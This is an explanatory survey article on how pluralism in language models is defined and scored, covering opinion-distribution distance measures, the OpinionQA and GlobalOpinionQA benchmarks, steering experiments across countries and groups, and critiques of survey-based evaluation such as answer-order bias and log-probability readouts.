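# Measuring pluralism in language models

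## What it means for a model to be pluralistic, and how that can be scored

People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about politics, morality and how to live. People disagree about these subjects, and many of the questions don't have a correct answer in the way that a sum in arithmetic does. A pluralistic model gives answers that reflect this disagreement instead of giving everybody the same view. Since 2023 researchers have built a series of tests for pluralism, which differ considerably, partly because a model can reflect disagreement in more than one way.

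*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Wu and Bodhwani, uses the hypothetical case of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep car access as it is. A model could describe all three positions in one answer. It could also argue from a single perspective when a user asks for one, for example by putting access for people with limited mobility first. Or it could give one short answer per conversation, and across many conversations favour broad expansion in 50%, exemptions in 30% and current access in 20%. A model might do any one of these well and the other two badly.

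### Three kinds of pluralism

The usual names for these behaviours come from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to a question presents all the reasonable answers and no others. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The set of reasonable answers is the question's "Overton window", a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

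To decide which answers belong in the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and keeping the groups that pass some threshold of support. In the streets example, a threshold of 25% would exclude the view of residents who want to keep car access. A very low threshold risks false balance, where a fringe position appears equal to a well-supported one.

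Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a stated perspective or a group's view when asked to. The perspective can be a culture, a school of thought or a single value. Some perspectives narrow the answer more than others. An ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while "answer as a resident over 65" allows several, because residents over 65 disagree with one another. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels encourage stereotyping, and that developers must still decide which perspectives a model may adopt.

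Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer about as often as a stated population does. Researchers need this when they use a model to simulate a population or pilot a survey. It suits a public chatbot less well. If one in five residents wanted to keep cars, one in five users would hear only the case for keeping them, with no sign that most residents disagree. The model would also often express harmful opinions that many people hold. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, and they recommend choosing among them based on how the model will be used.

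They also sort benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, into three pluralistic classes. Each has several objectives and measures them separately:

- A multi-objective benchmark reports every score, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and places one model above another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.
- A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether users can move a single model between different weightings of the objectives.
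- A jury-pluralistic benchmark represents each rater's judgement separately and then combines the judgements by an explicit rule, the welfare function.

The choice of welfare function can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose three raters give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all give another answer 0.6. The first answer has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.60, but the second scores higher, 0.6 to 0.1, under a rule that counts only the least satisfied rater. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula with one parameter for aversion to inequality. When the parameter is zero, the formula gives the average, and as it approaches infinity, the formula gives the least satisfied rater's score. Every version assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, which may be false.

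The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop first met at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. Its call for submissions to the 2026 meeting at the ICML conference, in *Pluralistic AI* (2026), lists "Evaluation metrics and datasets suitable for pluralistic AI" among its topics.

### Scoring coverage and steering

The natural score for Overton pluralism is viewpoint coverage, the share of the distinct views people hold on a question that an answer represents. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the views in the answer that people actually support. Suppose residents hold three views on car-free streets, and a model's answer presents two of them along with two that no resident holds. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2. If only coverage were measured, a model could raise its score just by listing more positions. The hard part of computing either score is deciding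 whether two passages of free text express the same view. OvertonBench, a 2026 benchmark, is one attempt to base that decision on human judgements.

For steering, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model with the group twice, before and after the instruction:

gain = D(unsteered model, group) − D(steered model, group)

Here D is any distance between two sets of answers. Suppose that 60% of a group favours some policy. The model favours it 50% of the time without instructions, and 90% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. If D is the gap in percentage points, it grows from 10 to 30, and the gain is −20. The instruction moved the model's answers in the right direction but so far that they ended up further from the group's. A test that only checked whether the instruction changed the answers would count this as a success.

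### Distances between opinion distributions

Distributional pluralism needs a more general D. An opinion distribution is the share of people, or of a model's probability, on each answer to a question. P(i) is the share of people who choose answer i, Q(i) is the share of the model's probability on that answer, and N is the number of answers. Researchers obtain Q in several ways, which can give quite different results, but the formulas are the same for all of them.

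Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Total variation distance equals 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a model answers the streets question 70/20/10 where residents split 50/30/20, the distance is ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2, so a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents' split.

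The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = ½ (P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log₂( P(i) / M(i) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. If it is used to compare people and model directly, swapping the two distributions changes the result, and the result is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Comparing each distribution with their midpoint avoids both problems. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measures similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance on GlobalOpinionQA, a test built from cross-national surveys. Some papers instead report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the quantity under the square root. For the streets example,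 the divergence is 0.03 and the distance is 0.18, or 0.15 with natural logarithms, so readers need to know which version a paper uses.

Neither formula depends on the order of the answers. The Wasserstein distance does. It is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other, where moving to a more distant answer costs more. With answers in order and one step between neighbours, it is a sum over cumulative shares:

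W(P, Q) = Σ |F(i) − G(i)|, for i from 1 to N − 1

F(i) is the share of people who chose answer i or an earlier one, and G(i) is the same share for the model. In the streets example, this gives |0.5 − 0.7| + |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.3.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, chose this distance for OpinionQA, their test built from US opinion polls, because poll answers usually form a scale. They divide the distance by its largest possible value, N − 1, and subtract the result from 1, so that 1 means a perfect match. To justify the choice, they use an extreme case in which every person answers A on a four-point scale from A, "A great deal", to D, "Not at all". The table adds a third model to the two they discuss.

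| Model's answers | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance | 1 − W/(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| All D | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Half A, half D | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

Total variation gives the model that always answers B the same score as the one that always answers D, although B is the neighbouring answer and D is at the opposite end of the scale, while the Wasserstein score distinguishes them. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking, since the half-and-half model does better than the all-B model on total variation but worse on the Wasserstein score.

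A real model can do better than chance on one measure and worse on another. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer 59 four-option questions on economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey, and compared the results with a uniform guess, which gives every option 25%. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which has had no training as an assistant, had an average total variation of 0.274, slightly worse than the uniform guess's 0.271. Its average Wasserstein distance was 0.443, much better than the uniform guess's 0.582. The model was putting its probability near the right answers without getting the individual shares right.

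The Wasserstein distance also has drawbacks. Numbering the options 1 to 4 assumes equal gaps between them, but nobody has shown that "A great deal" is as far from "A fair amount" as the next two options are from each other. Where the answers have no order, as in a list of political parties, the numbering makes no sense. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) therefore uses the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered answers and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones.

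*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses total variation for the same purpose. Total variation is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which any two different answers are equally far apart.

All three distances can also be small when a model leaves out a small group's answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0. The total variation is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. They recommend a separate check for missing answers.

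A distance also means little without something to compare it with, an objection that *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) raises against much of this work. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found that a uniform guess had a total variation distance of 0.363 from the human answers, averaged over their groups and questions, while the best model they tested had 0.226. Even when they drew 30 answers at random from the true human distribution, the sample was 0.115 away from it on average, through chance alone, so a distance of zero is not always achievable.

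### Why a score needs a named population

Every formula above contains P, the distribution of answers in a reference population, which is the group the model is scored against. This could be all US adults, one country, or one demographic group. The 50/30/20 split describes the residents of one city. Shopkeepers on the affected streets would split differently, as would the country as a whole, and the same model would get a different score against each. The choice of population is usually obvious for a survey simulation but not for a general chatbot with users all over the world, and Sorensen and colleagues leave the question open.

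A good score against a whole population does not carry over to its parts. Wu and Bodhwani show this with two groups of equal size and a question with two options. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that answers on behalf of each group gets them the wrong way round, with 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Over the whole population, people and model both choose A half the time:

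people: ½ (0.8) + ½ (0.2) = 0.5  
model: ½ (0.2) + ½ (0.8) = 0.5

The total variation is 0 overall but ½ (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6 within each group. The errors cancel in the average, so someone who saw only the overall score would call the model perfect. The case is hypothetical, but an overall score can't rule it out.

A model that gives everyone the same distribution of answers cannot match two groups that answer differently. Suppose two equally large groups choose answer A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that chooses A half the time matches the population exactly but is 0.3 away from each group, and moving closer to one group takes it further from the other. Santurkar and colleagues make the same point about real polls, where a model without steering cannot score 1 against every demographic group because the groups disagree.

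Averages over countries also have this weakness, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that theirs miss much of the variation within each country. Using smaller groups helps only up to a point, because each group has fewer respondents. If 50 out of 100 people in a subgroup chose an answer, the usual 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With a sample that small, two models whose distances from the subgroup differ by 0.03 are effectively tied.

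## Opinion polls as tests: OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, 2023

To score a model against a population, researchers need questions on which people disagree, a way to turn the model's output into an opinion, and a record of how the population answered. Opinion polls provide all three. Experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, and the options are fixed, so nobody has to interpret free text. Thousands of people have already answered, and pollsters know their age, income, religion and politics, so one poll gives an opinion distribution for the whole population and for many groups within it.

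Two teams built tests on this idea in 2023. The models they scored are long out of date, but researchers still use the tests' questions and formulas. For example, *Necessary for What?* (2026) uses one of OpinionQA's polls with models as recent as GPT-6.1 Terra.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects such as abortion, guns, automation and personal relationships. For each question, they computed the distribution of answers among the US public and within each of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

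The OpinionQA study put its questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict text from the internet. The other five had further training to give answers that people prefer, in most cases using human feedback.

The researchers used a log-probability readout to get an opinion distribution from a model. The prompt shows a question with lettered options, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers kept only the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gives 0.4 to A, 0.2 to B, 0.2 to C and the rest to other tokens, its opinion distribution is 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. Many questions also have a "Refused" option, which the researchers left out of the distribution because it doesn't fit on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". They compared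 refusal rates separately.

Their score, which they call alignment, is the Wasserstein score from the previous section averaged over a set of questions Q:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [ 1 − W(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1) ], summed over the questions q in Q

D₁ and D₂ are the two opinion distributions, and N is the number of answer options, excluding refusal. In the car-free streets example, W was 0.3 with three options, so the alignment is 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85. That model had a fifth of its answers on the wrong options, so a score in the 0.8s indicates a weaker match than it seems to.

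Santurkar and colleagues use the formula in three measures:

- Representativeness is the alignment between a population's answers and the model's answers to the bare question. The population can be the whole US public or one group.
- Steerability is the alignment with a group when the prompt describes that group. The researchers tried three ways of describing it: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member.
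- Consistency is the share of topics on which the group closest to the model is also the group closest to it overall.

The steerability score is generous because, for each question, it uses the description that brought the model closest to the human answers. Someone using the model without those answers wouldn't know which description to choose.

Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the US public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Some models trained with human feedback were further from the public than the base models, and the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 help explain why. On most questions, it put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than any real group of Democrats would give him. Its answers roughly matched the most common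 opinions of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement among them.

The further training also changed which groups OpenAI's models were closest to:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (further trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

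The base model is closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 is closest to liberals and people on high incomes. The OpenAI models with further training also leaned towards well-educated people. These are changes in how the groups rank by closeness to the model, though they are often summarised as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups. In absolute terms, text-davinci-003 is further than the base model from every group, including liberals.

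The pattern fits what is known about the people who gave OpenAI feedback for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with hardly any over 65. Santurkar and colleagues don't claim that this caused the pattern, since OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. AI21's further-trained model stayed close to the base models' pattern.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested whether prompts could steer models toward the views of 22 groups, using 500 especially contentious questions. Most models moved closer to the group in the prompt, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that had scored badly before still scored worse than the rest. Models were also inconsistent in which groups they matched across topics, with consistency scores between 0.39 and 0.62. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

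Santurkar and colleagues present OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched the US public perfectly would also match its prejudices, and a model that users could steer perfectly might only tell them what their own side thinks.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues extended the approach beyond the United States. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs in many countries. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with human feedback and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. For each country, they averaged their similarity score (1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance) over the questions.

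In the first of GlobalOpinionQA's three experiments, the model got the questions as worded in the surveys. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and most of the human feedback came from North Americans. Surprisingly, changing the amount of human-feedback training did not strongly affect which countries it resembled. This is evidence against a general rule that human feedback decides whose opinions a model reflects. It doesn't contradict OpinionQA, which compared groups within one country and used other companies' models.

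The model also put too much probability on a single answer. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked the model how someone from a given country would respond. They tried six countries, and the model's answers became more similar to those of people from the country named in the prompt.

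The third kind of prompt changed only the language of the questions, to Russian, Chinese or Turkish. This did not make the model's answers closest to those of people who speak the language. With questions in Russian, its answers were still closer to those from the US, Canada and some European countries than to those from Russia. In one case, when asked in Turkish about public calls for violent protest, the model's answer defended free speech. When asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model instead chose the option that the government should be able to prevent such statements, as 57% of people in Turkey did.

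### Movement and fidelity

Steering overshot on one question from the country experiment, whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians answer "morally unacceptable". The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time without steering and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as someone from Russia would. It explained that Russians hold conservative views and that Orthodox Christianity forbids sex outside marriage.

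In the before-and-after test of Wu and Bodhwani, the gap for this answer was about 30 percentage points before steering and 43 after it, so the gain is −13. The model moved 73 points and ended up further away. (A verdict on the whole question would need the distance over all four options.)

Wu and Bodhwani add that steering should leave a model's answers largely unchanged where groups don't differ. About 31% of Americans also call sex between unmarried adults unacceptable, so there was hardly any national difference on this answer, but the model produced one from a stereotype.

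In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models, with 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language. They compared persona steering, which tells the model to answer as if it came from a country, with a third-person prompt, which asks how someone from that country would answer. In the table, movement is the distance between the model's answers with and without the prompt, and gain is how much closer the prompt brought the model's answers to the country's real answers. All distances run from 0 to 1.

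| Model | Persona: movement | Persona: gain | Third person: movement | Third person: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |

A model that moves some distance can come closer to its target by at most that distance, and here the gain was always less than a third of it. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer per question and a single answer cannot match a divided population. But Qwen3 moved away from the real answers of Great Britain, Canada and the US when asked to predict them. The models did best on religion, and on countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India whose answers differ a lot from the models' default ones. They did worst on trust in institutions. They seem to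 reproduce the large, well-known contrasts between countries but not much of the detail.

Prompting a model to answer as someone from a particular country can work in one model and fail in another. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models were from the survey profiles of six countries. When GPT-5 was prompted to answer as someone from Japan, its distance from the US profile rose from 87 to 318, but its distance from Japan's barely changed, from 255 to 253. The same prompt reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from Japan's profile from 252 to 98.

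### What newer models score

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied OpinionQA's alignment formula to 144 World Values Survey questions and 66 countries and regions. The models gave verbalised distributions, meaning they wrote out a percentage for each option. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, 0.862. That is well above text-davinci-003's scores, but the survey, populations and readout all differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress since 2023.

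Comparisons between countries within the study are safer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the US and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. Although a Chinese company built the model, its answers were not especially close to China's. Liu and colleagues also scored the average of all countries' answers as if it were a model, and this average matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did.

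*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar inequality across 59 countries. Models simulated people from richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately, and changes that raised average accuracy did not always narrow the gap.

The evidence on language has become more mixed since 2023. Liu and colleagues found that asking in a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of their comparisons. For China, GPT-5's score rose from 0.835 in English to 0.860 in Chinese. Telling it in English to answer as a Chinese person raised the score more, to 0.895. Giving that instruction in Chinese raised GPT-5's score slightly further, to 0.898, and raised GPT-4's from 0.825 to 0.872. Jian and colleagues also found that native-language prompts usually help, though the effect depends on the model. But Wedgwood and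 colleagues found that changing only the language moved three of the four models they tested slightly further from the speakers' answers.

Some of this disagreement arises because the studies tested different things. Durmus and colleagues tested whether the speakers became the model's closest match, which is a harder standard to meet than the model moving any closer to them.

Scores with the same name can also measure different things. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports average alignment in Europe of between 0.581 and 0.745 for ten models. These scores come from comparing a model's answer with each respondent's, so they aren't comparable to GPT-5's 0.862, which comes from comparing whole distributions of answers.

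### Do models keep the differences between groups?

A model can be fairly close to every country and still make the countries too much alike, or too different. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this directly. For each question they average the answers of all countries, and then compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country and that average. The mean over countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD. Their score compares the model's with that of real people:

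CDP = CD(model) / CD(people)

A score of 100% means that countries differ as much in the model's answers as in reality. A lower score means the model understates the differences (flattening), and a higher score means it exaggerates them (caricature). Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% in another agree with a statement, while the model's answers put agreement at 60% and 40%. CD is 0.073 for the people and 0.007 for the model, so CDP is about 10%, even though the gap in the model's answers is a third of the real one. CDP is lower than a third because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. For the same reason, a CDP of 400% means the model's differences are about twice as large as the real ones.

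Chae and colleagues had four open-weight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, simulate people from up to six countries on World Values Survey questions and a personality test. CDP was 184% to 501% when the prompt gave only the respondent's country, and 14% to 59% when it gave a detailed profile covering work, religion, values and hobbies. But the detailed profiles had the best Jensen-Shannon score in six of eight comparisons, so a researcher using only that score would usually have chosen the method that most flattened the differences between countries.

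The ordinary score does not reveal this flattening because real differences between countries are small compared with the models' errors. On the World Values Survey questions, giving every country the same average answers would add only 0.022 to the divergence, while the models' typical error was 0.235. The flattening may partly come from the profiles, because the researchers drew each profile's religion and values without regard to its country.

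Chae and colleagues point out that CDP has a limitation too, because it ignores the direction of differences between countries. If the model in the example had swapped the two countries, giving 20% and 80%, it would still score a perfect 100%, so direction needs a separate check.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with public opinion in South Korea. Six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered eight two-option policy questions as 640 Korean personas. On average, the models' answers differed from the public's by 23 to 31 percentage points, while a guess of 50% on every question would have been off by only 9.

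GPT-6-sol's answers varied much too little. All of its personas preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, while 61% of the public did. Jang and colleagues then compared 110 pairs of groups, such as men and women, to see which group favoured an option more. GPT-6-sol's answers put the groups in the same order as the real survey in 49 pairs, reversed the order in 51 and tied in 10. None of the other models did much better.

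Models do better when they start from a real figure. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 a country's overall answers and asked them to predict those of a group within it. The models got the direction of the group's difference right 79% to 83% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A simple statistical model scored 77%. Imam does not name the data sources and founded a company that sells a rival model, so these numbers need some caution.

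Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small open-weight models to simulate survey respondents from 30 European countries. When the models were given only a respondent's age and gender, the simulated country averages did not correlate with the real ones (the median correlation across questions was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the survey answers of neighbouring countries gave more accurate estimates than either model.

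## Do survey answers measure a model's views? The dispute since 2023

OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and their successors are based on the assumption that a model's answer to a poll question reflects something stable about the model. Critics object that a model may choose an option because of its letter or position. They also argue that the same model can give very different opinion distributions depending on how researchers measure them, and that its choice from a fixed list may not match what it writes when a user raises the same subject.

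### Option order and labels

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, income and health insurance. They used OpinionQA's log-probability readout and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million human respondents.

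The spread of people's answers varies widely from question to question. People split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. A given model's answers were about equally spread on both questions, which suggested that the content of the question had little influence on its answers.

The researchers then kept the letters in alphabetical order and shuffled the answers attached to them. Averaged over all orders, a model that ignores the letters would choose A exactly as often as any other letter. They call the departure from this A-bias:

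A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

A-bias compares P(A), the average probability of the letter A over all answer orders, with 1/k, where k is the number of options. Suppose a model puts 90% on A in a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is labelled A. Its A-bias is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The model seems to be 90% in favour in one order and 90% against in the other. Averaging the two orders gives a 50/50 split, which the model gave in neither order.

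All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Models with further training as assistants were about as biased as base models. Once the researchers averaged over the orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to uniform on almost every question. Assistant models varied more between questions, and above 70 billion parameters the further training seemed to bring answers closer to the census.

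Census questions are about facts of the respondent's life, and a model has no sex or health insurance, so near-even answers are less surprising than they would be on abortion or guns. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' averaged answers were also more evenly spread than people's on the opinion surveys used in earlier studies.

Santurkar and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They repeated the OpinionQA analysis with the options in different orders and with other prompt templates, and their main findings held. This is good evidence against the idea that a preference for the letter A produced those findings, but it doesn't settle whether the answers that remain after shuffling contain much information.

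Newer models are also sensitive to question format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point scales to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models. Without changing the meaning of the questions, they reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option.

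The researchers compared the size of these effects with real differences between 15 countries. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on the four-point scale. Changing the layout often shifted a model's answers by more than this, so a study that used only one layout could easily mistake such a shift for a cultural leaning.

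Khan and colleagues also found that a model's match with a culture on some dimensions, such as individualism, poorly predicted its match on others. Santurkar and colleagues had found something similar in OpinionQA, where the groups that models matched changed from topic to topic.

### How near-uniform answers produce false alignment

Suppose a model gives 25% to each of four options on every question. Its total variation distance is 0.05 from a group that splits 28/27/23/22 and 0.45 from a group that splits 70/20/7/3. OpinionQA's alignment score is 0.96 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. The model seems to represent the first group far better, although its answers contain no information about either.

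Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this explains many of the differences that earlier studies attributed to training data. In their results, models appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. This may be why OpenAI's base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes in OpinionQA. The explanation fits text-davinci-003 less well, because that model's answers were far from evenly spread.

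*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranks 66 countries and regions by how closely their World Values Survey answers match the verbalised distributions of Olmo 3.1 32B when the prompt names no country. The same team had earlier compared models with these 66 places. Mongolia came second in the ranking, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The table compares the model's alignment scores with those of a uniform guess.

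| | Mongolia | Myanmar | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.888 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Uniform guess | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.092 |

Mongolians' answers are so evenly spread that a uniform guess scores 0.863. The model improves on a uniform guess by 0.092 for the United States but by only 0.025 for Mongolia, even though its scores for the two countries are nearly equal. Mongolia is an extreme case, and the other five models in the study ranked it between 8th and 26th.

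The scores do carry some information, however. Liu and colleagues also tested the six models on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, such as food and celebrations. For each model, they correlated its BLEnD accuracy with its verbalised alignment score across the eleven countries and regions that were also in their survey data. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.80. With only eleven places, these estimates are rough, but a score that reflected only the evenness of people's answers would have no obvious reason to correlate with a model's knowledge of each place.

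### Knowing a distribution and producing it

Meister and colleagues tested the log-probability readout with a biased coin. They told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the readout worked, the model would assign the token for heads a probability of about 70% when the coin had a 70% chance of heads. The probabilities were far off, even though the right number was in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model wrote out the percentages or produced a sequence of 30 flips in one reply.

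They found the same problem with opinions. Their benchmark uses questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to match the answers of groups such as Republicans or women. The table gives the average total variation distance, so lower is better, and a uniform guess scores 0.363.

| Model | Log-probability | Log-probability, rescaled | Sequence of 30 answers | Verbalised |
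|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

GPT-4 does worst of the three models when the distribution is read from log-probabilities and best when it writes out the distribution as text. With log-probabilities, all three models do worse than a uniform guess, mainly because they put nearly all their probability on one or two options. The rescaled column uses temperature scaling, which can flatten a distribution without changing which answer is most likely. This improves the two OpenAI models' results a lot and Llama's hardly at all.

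The 2023 studies relied on log-probabilities, so they probably underestimated what models could report about a group's opinions. Meister and colleagues compare a model's error when it produces a sequence of answers with its error when it states the percentages, and call the difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. The error is larger for the sequence of answers, by 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude 3 Opus.

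They also asked people to estimate the distributions, but only for the US opinion and book questions. The human estimates had an average distance of 0.250, somewhat worse than the 0.204 GPT-4 scored on the same questions with verbalised distributions. Meister and colleagues consider human performance a weak standard, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of their political opponents, and nobody would replace a poll with guesses about what others think.

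Another problem is that a model with a good verbalised score may not behave in line with it. Liu and colleagues asked three open-weight models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical person from each country. On 37% of questions, the most likely answer by log-probability differed from the answer with the highest percentage in the distribution the model wrote out. On those questions, a model set to always output its most probable token, which is a common setting, would never give the top answer from its verbalised distribution.

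The verbalised distributions still had better alignment scores (0.843 to 0.875, against 0.765 to 0.804), although the two readouts were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer. The verbalised distributions did better because their shape was closer to the spread of real opinion, though if anything slightly too flat. Mongolia's results show how much a flat distribution can raise the score.

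Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two readouts, the log-probabilities and the split the model writes down. Suppose the log-probabilities give 90/10 and the model writes 40/60. With a weight of 0.3 on the log-probabilities, the average is 55/45, so the first answer still leads, but by much less than in the log-probabilities. Across six models and three datasets, averaging raised the share of questions on which the top answer matched the model's behaviour from 71.6% to 95.6%. The average distance from human opinion also grew, from 0.288 to 0.338. However, the model itself never produces this average, which a researcher has to calculate afterwards.

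For models from 2026, the best evidence on the gap comes from outside opinion polling. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, used economic games and personality questionnaires. They obtained distributions both by prompting a model many times for individual responses and pooling them, and by asking it once for the percentages in the whole population. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the percentages. For first moves in the games, scaled from 0 to 100, the Wasserstein distance between Claude Opus 5's distribution and people's was 26.7 when it simulated players and 8.9 when it stated the percentages.

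The rankings of 17 models under the two methods correlated at 0.51. Models that describe a population well therefore tend to simulate it well, but there are large exceptions. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked second when it simulated people and last when it stated percentages. Someone who used stated percentages to choose a model for simulating respondents would have rejected one of the best.

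### Correcting models with human data

Real survey answers can reduce these errors. Meister and colleagues found that giving a model a group's answers to five similar questions worked better than only naming the group, for every model except GPT-3.5, and also reduced stereotyping. Without these examples, models answering as Democrats chose "very unlikely" 13% of the time when asked whether they would read a given book, compared with 33% for real Democrats. The examples made this gap much smaller.

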